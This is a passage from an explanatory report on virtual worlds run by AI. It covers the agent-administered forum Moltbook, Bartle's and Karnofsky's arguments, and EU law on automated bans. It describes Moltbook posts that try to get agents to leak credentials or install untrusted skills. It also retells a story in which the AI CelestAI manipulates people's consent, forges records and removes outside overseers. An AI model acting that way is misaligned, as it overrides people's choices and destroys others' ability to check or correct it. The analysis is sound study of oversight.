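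A new version of the model could also change the physics without anybody intending it. Programmers who update an ordinary game can list what changed by comparing the old code with the new. Retraining changes numbers throughout a neural network, and none of them is labelled as the length of a jump, so a developer could shorten every jump by a tenth without knowing it. Gomez and colleagues' speech classifiers disagreed on many difficult statements despite being equally accurate, which suggests that two equally realistic world models could easily differ on difficult jumps.

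If many companies build on one supplier's model, an update could change what is possible in all their worlds on the same day. The operators would have no more say in it than the residents. If the update broke a rooftop route that a resident had spent months practising, the resident could fairly complain about a lack of constancy, in Fuller's sense, though the operator might honestly reply that it had changed nothing.

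Unexpected changes to a generated world, such as a castle gaining an extra tower, matter little for now. Genie 4 sessions are short, nobody loses property, and in a private world the user may even enjoy the surprise. The problem becomes serious once a generated world lasts, several people share it, and they can own things there.

### Testing physics instead of reading it

People don't need to read a law of physics to rely on it. They can plan around gravity because it works the same way every time. Residents of an ordinary game world also learn most of its physics by trying things, and hardly any of them read the code. They could learn the physics of a world generated by a neural network in the same way if it behaved consistently.

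This reply is good but limited, and developers can do a lot to make it true. Popular AI proposes simple tests that anyone could repeat, such as leaving an object behind a wall, walking away and coming back to look for it. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* recommends replaying the same actions under controlled conditions and checking specific claims about the rules, such as which events should reduce a player's health. A developer could run thousands of these tests on the old and new versions of a model before releasing an update. If jumps had become shorter, the comparison would show it, and the operator could warn residents or reject the new version.

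The same survey warns that a collision test should use the game's own specified rules and not assume that realism is the aim, since a game may be designed so that players bounce off walls. Someone therefore has to write down how the world is meant to behave, at least for the things that get tested, and that document would already be most of a published rulebook.

Tests can also miss rare failures. A door that fails 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of working in all 1,000 trials of a test. In a world where residents open 100,000 doors a day, that failure rate would mean about 300 failures daily. Residents who want to get through a wall will also look for the odd angles and unusual places that the testers left out. GameNGen malfunctioned in parts of Doom that its training program had never explored.

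Hybrid designs go further towards solving the problem, because they give an operator facts to look up. In a dispute about the chest, the operator can check whether the player had the key, as with code that applies a language model's choices. How much the operator can check depends on the design. PlayGen2's table could show where a player stood before and after passing through a wall, but not why it happened, because the reason would remain inside the network. In the *State World Models* design, the operator could point to the rule that produced the result.

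The picture can still contradict the record. In the *State World Models* design, the record always takes precedence. If the chest is locked in the record but the video model draws it open, the system logs a drawing error and continues. This is sensible, but a player who saw the chest open will feel cheated. The consequences could be worse in a fight. When the PlayGen2 team put two players in one world, each player's pictures left out the opponent in about 5% of the moments when the opponent should have been visible. A player could therefore lose to someone who was in the record but not on the screen. Anyone judging an appeal would have to consider both the record and what the player saw.

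An operator can combine ordinary code and neural networks in one world. Zhang and colleagues added health and death to PlayGen2 as code and left movement to the networks. A larger world could use code for doors, property and injuries, and a network for weather, grass and the way a cloak moves in the wind. But the code would also need a rule for fire. Without one, if a resident burned down a locked door, the network would show ash while the code still recorded the door as locked.

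## Moltbook, a social network run by an AI agent

In January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht put an AI agent in charge of running a whole site, Moltbook, from day to day. Game companies and chat platforms give AI systems narrower jobs, such as flagging a suspected cheat or blocking a message. Moltbook looks like the forum Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and thousands of communities. Only AI agents are supposed to post there, but humans can watch.

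An agent here is a language model inside a program that lets it act for its owner, for example by answering email or running commands. Many of Moltbook's members use OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the owner's computer. OpenClaw agents gain abilities from "skills", which Willison describes as packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. Moltbook is one of these skills. An owner sends the agent a link, and the agent joins by following the instructions there.

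### What Schlicht handed over

Schlicht wanted to give his agent a purpose beyond "managing to-dos or answering emails", according to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* He installed OpenClaw on a new Mac mini and named the agent Clawd Clawderberg, after Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that he explained his idea to the agent and that the two soon had a working prototype. The site claimed 1.5 million members five days after he began.

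Accounts differ on who built Moltbook. According to a Fortune profile (2026), Schlicht watched as the agent built it from scratch. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Schlicht and the agent coded it together. Schlicht himself said he had "a vision for the technical architecture" and did not write a line of code. AI therefore seems to have written the program, but it is unclear how closely Schlicht directed the work.

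The evidence about who ran the site is weaker. Euronews (2026) reported that Schlicht had handed control to Clawderberg, which made announcements, welcomed new agents and moderated the conversation. The Week's *Moltbook* gave a similar description. Both relied on one interview that Schlicht gave to NBC News, so they don't confirm each other. Schlicht is the main witness to Clawderberg's work, but he said of the agent in the same interview, "I have no idea what he's doing."

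Independent data show some traces of moderation. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments up to 9 March 2026 for *Form Without Function*. The site had flagged 10% of the posts and 1.1% of the comments as spam, but a flag does not show whether Clawderberg, Schlicht or an ordinary filter applied it. Some decisions may also have come from Moltbook's communities, which have their own roles and controls over what members see, according to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026). The agent plausibly deleted spam and banned accounts, but the evidence does not tie any particular deletion or ban to it.

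### Four early failures

The most serious failure was in the code. Moltbook stored its records with Supabase, a database service, and its web page contained a key to the database. This is normal, because rules in the database should limit what a visitor with the key can do, but Moltbook had no such rules. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found the key within minutes and could read login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, and edit any post.

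Wiz contacted the site's maintainer by direct message on X on the evening of 31 January. The repair took four rounds because the researchers kept finding more gaps, and it was finished just under three hours after they reported the fault. Wiz mentions a "maintainer" and a "team" without naming anyone, so Clawderberg may have helped write the fixes, but outsiders had to find the problem. The fault also weakens the evidence about the site's first days, since anyone who found it could have posted as any agent, presumably including Clawderberg.

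The membership figure was inflated because the code did not limit registrations. Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Gal Nagli, a Wiz researcher, told Huamani that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts.

Far fewer accounts ever posted; Zerhoudi and colleagues counted about 121,000. They concluded that there were no bot farms because nearly every X account linked to an agent controlled only one. This doesn't rule out bot farms, since one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that one message was posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names, and suggests that a few operators may have been running many agents.

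Humans could also post as agents by sending the site the same kind of request that an agent's software sends. The site had a rule against this but no way to enforce it. The rule was also vague. Even if a site could prove that software had sent a post, the owner might have dictated every word. Nobody knows how many posts people wrote or steered.

Spam had more than one cause. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 64% of the posts in the largest community, called "general", were automated attempts to create units of a cryptocurrency. There were about 533,000 of these posts, four times as many as the site flagged as spam for any reason. Whoever was moderating could be excused for allowing them during the first two weeks, because Moltbook's instructions did not forbid cryptocurrency promotion in that community until 14 February. But the posts continued after that date, when there was a rule to apply.

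### Rules that members carry out

Moltbook publishes its rules as files for agents. An OpenClaw agent has a "heartbeat", a timer that makes it work through a list of tasks at regular intervals. The Moltbook skill has the agent add a visit to the site to that list. The agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follows it, perhaps reading the feed, commenting and writing a post. Other files describe what agents can do and, from February, set limits for newcomers.

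This meets Fuller's standard of promulgation very well, since members receive the current instructions twice an hour. It does less well on constancy. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the files and found six changes between 31 January and about 1 March. The copies don't show whether Schlicht or Clawderberg decided on each change.

Whoever edits the checklist has more power than most administrators. A human forum can ask members to post less, but Moltbook can put the request into the tasks that their software performs. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared activity before and after each change, and concluded that hard limits and explicit steps alter agents' behaviour while general advice does not. Their figures support this less firmly than they suggest:

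| Date | Change | Reported effect | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | At most 3 posts and 20 comments on an agent's first day | First-day actions fell 88% | Almost all commenting stopped, which a limit of 20 would not cause |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in "general" | Cryptocurrency posts there fell 83% | Other posts there fell about 79% |
| 25 February | Maths puzzle to verify that the author is an AI | Share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% | Rules on following other agents were relaxed in the same update |
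| About 1 March | Agents told not to post just because time has passed | Posts fell 48% | Only four days of data after the change |

The 79% comes from the study's own numbers. Cryptocurrency posts made up 40.5% of the community's posts before the rule and 35.7% afterwards, so other posts must have fallen nearly as fast. Something other than the rule probably caused most of the drop. New agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day after the limit of three took effect, so the limit can't have stopped everyone.

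Where agents posted is better evidence of the files' influence, though nobody seems to have intended this effect. Every posting example in the archived copies used the "general" community, and 63% of all posts went there. Excluding cryptocurrency messages, it still received about 38% of the remaining posts, although agents could choose from 5,400 communities. An administrator can apparently steer such members through the examples it chooses.

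### Did the agents police one another?

Moderation matters more on Moltbook than on most forums because an instruction in a post could lead an agent to reveal a password or run a harmful program on its owner's computer. *When Agents Talk* (2026) classed 18.28% of posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious. The malicious posts included attempts to collect credentials and to get agents to install untrusted skills, often in the middle of ordinary technical discussion. Some campaigns could produce thousands of posts in minutes.

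Two early studies found that agents responded to bad behaviour without a central moderator. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reported that posts with risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that enforced a norm, such as warnings. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they objected to breaches of a community's norms, even in communities other than their own. They rarely escalated quarrels and tended to drop out instead.

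Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence that agents enforced norms. Only 0.01% of the links they classified between messages were conflicts, and 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments had a downvote. These results fit the earlier ones if objections were more common under risky posts but still very rare overall. The objections may also have had little effect on offenders, because 91% of authors never returned to their own threads.

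A moderator could have done more. Zerhoudi and colleagues used an automatic classifier and attributed a fifth of the toxic, manipulative and malicious material to ten accounts. The classifier surely made mistakes, but the most prolific account was also posting near-identical comments on a huge scale, which is easy to detect. The ten accounts had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes in total. Schlicht said Clawderberg was looking at all the new posts. If so, it overlooked these accounts for a long time, tolerated them, or lacked the means to stop them.

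### Who could challenge a deletion?

Probably no one could meaningfully challenge a deletion. Published descriptions of Moltbook's moderation don't mention an appeal procedure, and the founder, who did not know what his agent was doing, could hardly have explained its decisions. According to Platformer, agents set up a community for reporting faults in the site, but it would be a forum in Bovens's sense only if someone had to respond to the complaints.

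The human owner would usually be the one with an interest in an appeal. A banned agent loses nothing it could be compensated for, but its owner may have spent time and money on it. Owners could not take part in the forum directly, however, because the site was designed to keep people from posting. Wiz got a quick response because it had found an alarming fault and knew how to reach the maintainer. An owner complaining about one missing post would have had much less leverage.

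Moltbook therefore always had a human operator. Clawderberg may have done the routine work, but Schlicht chose its powers and could revoke them.

### After the sale to Meta

In March 2026, six weeks after Moltbook launched, Meta bought it for an undisclosed price and hired Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr (Fortune, 2026). They were due to start work at Meta's AI research division on 16 March (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

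Within days of the purchase, the site changed its terms of service. Users must now be at least 13 years old and take full responsibility for what their agents do, according to Digital Today. AiNews' *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* notes that this includes what the agents fail to do. If a member's agent posts a scam, the member is responsible, even if the agent acted unprompted. The same principle would make Meta responsible for an agent that wrongly deletes a member's post, but the reported changes cover only users' responsibility.

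Posting probably continued well after the sale. The October 2026 revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers more than 4 million posts by about 185,000 active agents, three times as many posts as Zerhoudi and colleagues had collected by 9 March. It is unclear whether Clawderberg still moderates any posts.

One site's first weeks are too little evidence to establish an error rate for AI administrators in general. They don't establish one for Clawderberg either, because the public evidence does not separate the agent's decisions from those of its owner or of other software. The case is more useful as an example of delegation. Within days, Schlicht had given an agent authority over a site with more than a million registered accounts, without arranging a way to find out how the agent used it. If each of the 131,657 spam flags on posts had included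 a reason and identified who or what applied it, a few people could have checked a sample in an afternoon.

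## Worlds run wholly by an AI in philosophy, fiction and research

In a world run wholly by an AI, the AI would hold all five powers, from writing the rules to controlling the physics, and nobody would routinely overrule it. No such world is known to exist, and even Moltbook had a person above its administrator. But game designers, philosophers and a fiction writer have thought hard about what living in one would involve.

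### Gods and governments

Richard Bartle, who helped write MUD, the first virtual world, argued in *Why Governments aren't Gods and Gods aren't Governments* (2006) that game companies are the gods of their worlds rather than the governments. Legal scholars were increasingly treating the companies as governments, and as bad ones, because they punished players without trial, exiled them and destroyed their property. Bartle did not dispute that companies did these things. In a later talk, *Gods and games* (2011), he defined a god as someone who can change the physics of a reality, though not of their own.

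A government has to work within the physics of its world, so it can only forbid theft and try to catch thieves. A god can make theft impossible, as Habitat's staff did inside the city limits. Bartle concluded that, unlike a government, a god cannot be deposed or give up its powers.

Bartle's main example for the second, less obvious claim is LambdaMOO, a text-based world whose developers tried to serve the players by making whatever changes they requested. The players could not agree on a form of government, but Bartle thought the deeper trouble was that their power was an illusion, because the developers still had to choose whether to carry out each request, even if they did not want that choice. Another game, A Tale in the Desert, gave players a lot of self-government and was open about the developer's veto. In Bartle's view, a developer who shares power this way is still a deity.

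Bartle also recounts how a player called Rainz killed Lord British, the ruler of Ultima Online, while Richard Garriott, the designer of the Ultima games, was playing him. The company later banned Rainz, officially for earlier offences. Rainz could kill Garriott's character, but could not attack the company's power to ban players, which lay outside the game.

The historian Timothy Burke took the opposite view in *Play of State*, arguing that a company acts as the state whether it forbids players to sell their characters on eBay or allows it. Companies seem to act as states in some cases and as gods in others. A ban on eBay sales is an act of government because players can disobey it and someone has to catch them, whereas code that ties a sword to its owner is a god's act because players cannot disobey it. By this test, anti-cheat systems and speech filters that punish people after the fact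 are forms of government, while a world model that decides who falls off a roof acts as a god.

Bartle wanted real governments to let developers run their virtual worlds without interference. A law against virtual theft, for example, would ruin a game about escaping from a prison camp, where prisoners and guards are supposed to steal from each other. But he also noted that developers are only forced to listen to players because players are free to quit. His argument against government interference therefore gets weaker as it becomes harder for players to quit.

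He considered a cooperative in which players own the world and elect its gods. He thought it might work, especially in a social world, but a hostile group could win office and change the physics to drive out its opponents before any court could act. In *Horses and the user-governed world*, the designer Raph Koster raised the more practical difficulty that even a self-governing world needs programmers who can alter its reality, servers in a particular place, and money. An AI could replace many of the programmers, but someone would still own the servers and pay the bills.

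### When residents cannot leave

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual worlds are real and that people can lead meaningful lives in them. In one chapter he asks how we should build a virtual society. If Chalmers is right, an administrator who treats a resident unjustly commits a real injustice and cannot easily excuse it by saying the world is only a game. He told the New Statesman (2022) that he expects virtual reality to become less like a theme park and more like life on Earth in general.

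In an interview published by the Taipei Times (2022), Chalmers said there were obvious reasons to fear a future in which corporations control "everything in our environments". When Epoché Magazine (2022) pressed him on corporate control, he said that he leaned towards optimism and that his book was about what virtual reality makes possible in principle. Even if a good life in a virtual world is possible, the book cannot settle whether a particular resident has one, because that depends on the administrator.

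Chalmers's residents can mostly take their headsets off, but Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, considered people who could not. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he imagined conscious people who exist as software, perhaps copied from human brains, and live in a simulated environment. Whoever ran that environment would have almost unlimited control over them. A kind controller could abolish hunger and disease and make it impossible for residents to punch each other, while a cruel one could copy people and force the copies to work.

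Karnofsky's main fear is permanence, which he calls lock-in. Human regimes end partly because rulers die, populations change and resources run out, but digital people and their surroundings need not age or decay. He describes a community that forms its own government, which turns authoritarian and repeals basic rights. The head of the government then gets access to the source code and makes certain facts unchangeable, such as who is in power. If residents were about to overthrow the ruler, the software could block the decisive act or return the whole community, including the people in it, to an earlier state, so that they would not remember how close they had come.

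Only someone outside could then change the world, for instance by hacking or destroying the server. After a long period of space settlement, the server might be light-years from anyone who cared. But Karnofsky points out that the same mechanism could permanently protect human rights or keep dictators out.

Karnofsky called his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in “most important century”*, with no detailed technical report behind it. He also accepted that competition between societies might keep things changing. His scenario doesn't require an AI ruler, but an AI ruler would make it easier, because a human dictator needs loyal programmers and guards, who may change their minds.

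In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggests giving each person a separate simulated world, so that nobody has to compromise with anyone else's values. The half of Habitat's residents who wanted murder allowed could have had it without imposing it on the other half. But the paper quotes a passage by the writer Daniel Faggella in which a single ruler, called a "Singleton", governs the physical world and keeps the computers safe. Each resident would depend on the Singleton and have no neighbours to help if it behaved badly.

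In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom supposes that people have developed superintelligent AI safely and govern it well, then asks what would give their lives meaning. Because the book assumes good governance, it offers little help in deciding who should run such a world.

### A game that persuades its players to stay

"Friendship Is Optimal", a 2012 story by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, follows an AI that starts out running an ordinary commercial game and gains total control. Hasbro commissions an online game based on My Little Pony, and the developer, Hanna, builds an AI called CelestAI to run it. Its one goal is to satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies. According to the TV Tropes wiki page *Friendship is Optimal*, CelestAI controls every character that isn't a player. It eventually finds a way to move people's minds into the game permanently, which destroys their bodies.

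Hanna has forbidden CelestAI to coerce anyone into the game, and it must get spoken or written consent before it uploads a person or alters a mind. But CelestAI has to obey only the exact wording, which does not require consent to be informed or sober. Lars, a businessman who has profited from the game, despises the ponies. At one of the game's centres he gets drunk on a single virtual beer, apparently because CelestAI has put far more alcohol into his blood than one beer would, and he agrees to be uploaded. CelestAI persuades the lonely David to upload with a bleak account of his chances in dating. It rarely lies outright, because people could stop trusting it, but it leaves things out.

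Lars has a terrible first month as a pony. He then learns that CelestAI could have altered his mind so that he enjoyed it, and that he would have refused if it had offered at the start. When he asks why it didn't arrange things so that he would want the change, CelestAI stares at him, and he realises that it used the terrible month to do so. He asks for the change and gets it, having formally consented at every step.

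Steven Bukal, an early reader, observed that people who talk freely with a superintelligence probably leave in the state of mind it aims to produce. If so, consent that the administrator obtains is weak evidence of what a person would have chosen after talking to someone else.

Residents of the game have perfect health. Hardly any of them tire of life there over hundreds of millions of years, and CelestAI can remove boredom from the minds of those who do. Readers split about evenly between seeing a utopia and a horrifying dystopia, according to *MLP*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website. A typical reaction was that it would be hell, but better than the present world. Outside the game, CelestAI turns the Earth and then whole galaxies into computers and kills every creature that does not meet its definition of a human, none of which affects the residents' satisfaction.

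Iceman has since retracted the story as a forecast, arguing that language models learn human values from text and work "nothing like" CelestAI. The essay *Varieties of Doom* calls the retraction premature. Iceman's objection is a good reason to doubt the ending, where an AI with a badly worded goal consumes the universe, but the scenes with Lars and David require only a very persuasive administrator that has a target to meet and is the one asking for consent.

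### How good are the cases for and against?

The strongest argument for an AI administrator is that it could pay attention to everyone all the time. No human staff could read all of Roblox's messages, and an AI would answer a resident who had a problem at four in the morning. But attention is useful only with good judgment. Moltbook's worst accounts kept posting even though its administrator was supposedly reading everything.

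The low cost of AI administration matters most to small operators. Roblox handled 3.1 million appeals in the European Union in 2025. At ten minutes each, human review would take about 290 full-time employees, which a large company could afford, unlike a hobbyist. Cheap administration could also lead to more worlds, making it easier for residents to leave a bad one, though they would still lose their friends and possessions there.

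An AI also has no use for rare items, no relatives among the players and no pride to be hurt when somebody kills its character. This would remove some familiar kinds of corruption, but it would not make the administrator neutral, because the operator can build its own interests into the AI's goal. A company that earns money from time spent in its world could tell the AI to maximise that time. CelestAI has no greed or malice either, and the harm comes entirely from the goal it was built to pursue.

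The first objection to a world run wholly by an AI is that its values may be fixed. Hanna wrote CelestAI's goal once, for a toy company's game, and nobody could amend it later. Residents currently have more reason to fear that an AI's values will change, because suppliers often replace their models. Fixed rules can also be a benefit, as in Karnofsky's example of permanent human rights. CelestAI's values are dangerous because the people who live under them cannot correct a mistake.

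A harder problem is that the administrator can shape residents' preferences, which undermines their ratings as a measure of success. Suppose a resident rates her life at 50 out of 100 because she misses her old friends. Bringing the friends into the world would raise her rating to 80, while talking her out of missing them would raise it to 95. An AI that maximises ratings will choose the second, and she may sincerely thank it. Advertisers and friends also change what people want, but they compete with one another, whereas the administrator controls the whole setting.

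Judging the result by what she wanted before would help. But people often have good reasons to change their minds, and an administrator that held her to her old wishes forever would also harm her. A better protection would be for her to state, before she deals with the administrator, which kinds of influence she accepts. Lars, for example, would surely have ruled out being made drunk. Somebody else would hold the statement.

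The last objection is that nobody has independent power over the administrator. A judge could order Activision to unban b00lin because the company was within the court's reach. In Bartle's hierarchy, real governments stand above developers, so players who fail to persuade a developer can appeal to its government. An AI that a company runs on rented servers fits into this hierarchy. CelestAI escapes it by moving the citizens, and eventually the hardware, out of any government's reach. Its residents have also lost the freedom to leave, which Bartle considered players' only real hold over a developer.

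The advantages of an AI administrator are mostly in routine work, while the dangers arise mostly when it is wrong and nobody can intervene. An operator could get much of the benefit while keeping people able to overrule the AI, but someone would still have to find out that it was wrong.

### What residents can know from inside

In a note to his essay, Bartle remarks that if our own universe had a form of government built into its physics, we could not tell it apart from any other natural law. Residents of a world run by an AI could be in a similar position about nearly everything, including whether their administrator is honest. The argument rests on three premises:

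1. Everything that residents learn about their world reaches them through the administrator, including records and what other residents say.
2. The administrator can make a false display that looks exactly like a true one.
3. It never makes a slip that residents notice and remember.

If all three hold, an honest administrator and a dishonest one produce the same experiences, so no experience can be evidence for either. Chalmers made a similar point about reality as a whole on the FUTURES Podcast, where he said he doesn't think anyone will ever prove they are not in a simulation. Most people can live with that because they have no particular reason to suspect a simulator. Residents of an AI-run world may find it harder to accept, because they know their administrator exists and may recently have decided a case against them.

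The third premise is the easiest to put into numbers. Let *h* be the probability that a resident gives to the administrator's honesty at the start, and *s* the chance that any one check would expose a dishonest administrator. Assume that an honest one always passes and that the checks are independent. After *n* clean checks, the probability of honesty is:

*h* / [*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *s*)ⁿ]

For a resident who starts at 80%, this gives:

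| Chance that a check exposes a lie | After 10 clean checks | After 100 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 1% | 82% | 92% |
| 10% | 92% | over 99.99% |

Residents can benefit from a test that has only a 1% chance of catching a lie if they check often, in different ways and at times the administrator can't predict. Repeating the same check helps much less, because a lie that passed once will probably pass again.

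The calculation also assumes that a world with an honest administrator is consistent, but today's generated worlds drift too much for that. If discrepancies are as common under an honest administrator as under a dishonest one, residents learn nothing from finding one, and a dishonest administrator can always blame a glitch. Reliable physics would make lies easier to detect.

An operator can weaken the second premise by dividing control. If ordinary code writes the record of events and the AI cannot edit it, it is harder for the AI to falsify the past. This works only if residents can read the record without going through the AI.

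The first premise is false for anyone who can take off a headset. Two players who suspect the administrator has told them different things can call each other. Residents in the story have no such independent witnesses. Many of a resident's companions are minds CelestAI created for that resident's benefit. *Varieties of Doom* describes them as full people, but also describes everyone a resident meets as CelestAI in disguise. Even a sincere companion may be an unreliable witness. When CelestAI gives David's friend Butterscotch a full mind, it also revises parts of her history, including the constant bullying she had suffered.

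Records kept outside the simulated world would defeat the first premise if residents could reach them. A person with a headset can compare the outside copy with what the administrator showed. Someone who lives entirely inside would receive the copy through the administrator, which could forge it. Cryptography can normally reveal a forged message, but the administrator would run the computer that did the check and, for Karnofsky's digital people, the resident's brain as well.

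Outside records are still useful because outsiders can check them and replace a dishonest administrator. Residents would then have a reason to trust the administrator that did not depend on what it showed them. They would have to confirm before entering that such outsiders existed, and then rely on them to keep checking. CelestAI shows how this protection could fail. It deletes copies of Hanna's research from every website it can find and persuades qualified programmers to move into the game. It does this to prevent hostile AIs, a serious danger in the story, where one rival was about to release a plague. But each departure leaves fewer people who could understand what CelestAI is doing, and decades later the last human outside dies.

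### Agents in EVE Online

The nearest research starts with AI agents as players, the bottom of Bartle's hierarchy. EVE Online is a space game in which thousands of people have shared one universe since 2003 and created their own economy, alliances and wars. In 2026, Google DeepMind invested an undisclosed sum in the game's developer, the Icelandic studio Fenris Creations (formerly CCP Games), according to heise online's *"Eve Online": Google DeepMind to use Sci-Fi game as research environment*.

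*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) sets out DeepMind's programme in stages. The agents begin in an offline copy of EVE Online, away from live players. They then move to EVE Frontier, a related game with parts that players can program, where the researchers want to study how humans and agents can coexist. DeepMind would consider bringing agents into EVE Online itself, or the shooter EVE Vanguard, only once their abilities were mature.

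EVE suits research on memory and planning because an alliance may take months to build and a betrayal can matter years later. An administrator would need the same abilities to keep track of a long dispute. But playing well is weak evidence that an agent would administer a world well, since one that trades honestly when rivals can punish it might behave differently if it controlled the physics. The announced stages do not include giving an agent that control.

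The partnership has already produced Aura Guidance, which uses Google's Gemini to help new pilots. It draws on players' questions and answers from the game's help channel for beginners. It makes no rulings, but it has some influence on what newcomers believe about their world. Pilots who doubt its answers can still ask other players.

World of ClaudeCraft, a small online role-playing game that runs in a web browser, was built with an AI's help but is operated by its developer. PC Games' *Ist das die Zukunft von MMOs?* (2026) reports that a hobby developer made it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reportedly in 48 hours for about $200, and apparently reused some existing artwork and other material. The game has nine character classes, about 60 quests, trading and duels, and it attracted thousands of players in June 2026. PC Games does not describe Claude as having any role in administering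 it.

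## European law on automated bans, and Meta's wrongful bans of 2026

Many of the complaints about automated bans in 2026 came from users of Facebook and Instagram, whose owner, Meta, is replacing human reviewers with language models. Losing an account on either service is much like being permanently banned from a game, because the person also loses whatever they had built there. Some of these users live in the European Union, where two laws regulate such bans in detail.

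### Deleted accounts and automated replies

Camille Hanson and her husband teach English online from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. Hanson appealed. A week later, Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not request another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) takes the case from a New York Times investigation. According to Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, Meta never told Hanson which post had broken the rules.

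Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost accounts that held 20 years of memories and could reach only AI chatbots (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human*). Meta closed her appeal within minutes. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription that she believed included human support, but it gave her another chatbot, which closed her ticket (SmarterArticles, 2026, *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal*). In Brazil, a Meta system mistook three job listings for fraud and suspended the page of a small newspaper with 45,000 followers. LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine* reports that the newspaper had checked the jobs with the employers.

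These stories are hard to reconcile with what Meta promised. When it announced its new enforcement systems in March, Meta (2026) wrote that people would keep "a key role" in appeals against disabled accounts. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) makes a stronger promise, with people "making the final decision". That requires a person in each case, whereas a key role could mean checking samples. A refusal within minutes suggests that no person was involved, though a hurried reviewer could also respond that quickly.

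Nobody outside Meta knows how many of its bans are wrong. People Over Platforms' *64,000+ Signatures and What Comes Next* (2026) reports that a petition about them had 64,000 signatures by the end of April 2026, by the campaign's own count. People can sign without having lost an account, and some who lost one will have deserved it. Meta reports that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the content on its two platforms, but this figure doesn't count accounts, and it is a share of everything people post rather than of removals. If Meta removed 1% of posts and one removal in 20 was a mistake, the figure would be 0.05%. In January 2025, a senior Meta executive estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, and the company later said it had halved its errors in the United States.

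The cause of the wrongful bans is less certain than headlines suggest. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that language models had replaced people for about half of review requests by June 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* used the same Financial Times report but dated the change to 2025. Meta says the new models make 13% fewer errors than people. It told the New York Times that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, those cases are evidence about automated bans and poor appeals, but not about language models. Hackers had seized the accounts of one of the five users before Meta deleted them over alleged child abuse material, and Ault suspects that someone tried to break into hers.

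Meta did admit that software was to blame in one prominent case. On 17 October 2026, it suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings protest coalition for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace reports that a spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he blamed "automated protections" that had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles in bursts. Meta can also provide prompt human review when under a court order. In the same month, Brazil's electoral court ordered it to treat two presidential candidates equally, and its response included human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts.

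### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU regulation covering online services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so it protects the Hansons in Portugal but not Ault in Canada. To see what it requires, suppose an operator suspends a player for 30 days because a speech classifier detected a slur in a game's chat. The articles cited below are from the adopted text published by the Council of the EU (2022).

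Article 14 requires the operator's terms to describe its moderation tools and procedures, "including algorithmic decision-making, and human review", in clear language. The player should have been able to read that software monitors the chat and what can happen as a result. Activision's published rules seem to fall short of this duty because they leave it unclear whether an employee hears a clip before a mute. Fenwick advises studios to check that their terms accurately describe how they use automation.

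Operators must also announce significant changes to their terms, but replacing the moderation model may not count as one. The Decoder reports that Meta told staff to switch moderation from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. Meta did not have to change its written standards to do this, although replacing a model can reverse many borderline decisions.

Article 15 requires a public report at least once a year. The report must include the number of complaints and reversals, and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. The article doesn't define accuracy, so companies can publish figures as hard to interpret as Meta's 0.1%. A player can't use the report to find out whether a particular suspension was a mistake, but researchers and regulators can compare one year with the next.

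Article 17 gives the suspended player a right to a statement of reasons by the time the suspension begins. The statement must include the facts the operator relied on, the rule and why the operator thinks the player broke it, any use of automation in detecting or deciding the case, and the ways to challenge the decision. A good statement would identify the remark and the match, and explain that a classifier had flagged the remark. Electronic Arts' "three dots" would plainly fail these requirements. Hanson's notice named a policy but apparently no post, so it probably failed them too.

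Article 20 gives the player at least six months to complain free of charge. If the complaint shows that the penalty was unjustified, the operator must reverse it without undue delay. The original suspension can be fully automatic, but the operator can't decide the complaint "solely on the basis of automated means", and qualified staff must supervise the decision.

A player who loses the complaint can go to court or, under Article 21, to a certified settlement body, whose rulings do not bind the operator. The operator must tell the player about these options. If the reply to Hanson said only that no further review was possible, it misled her about her rights.

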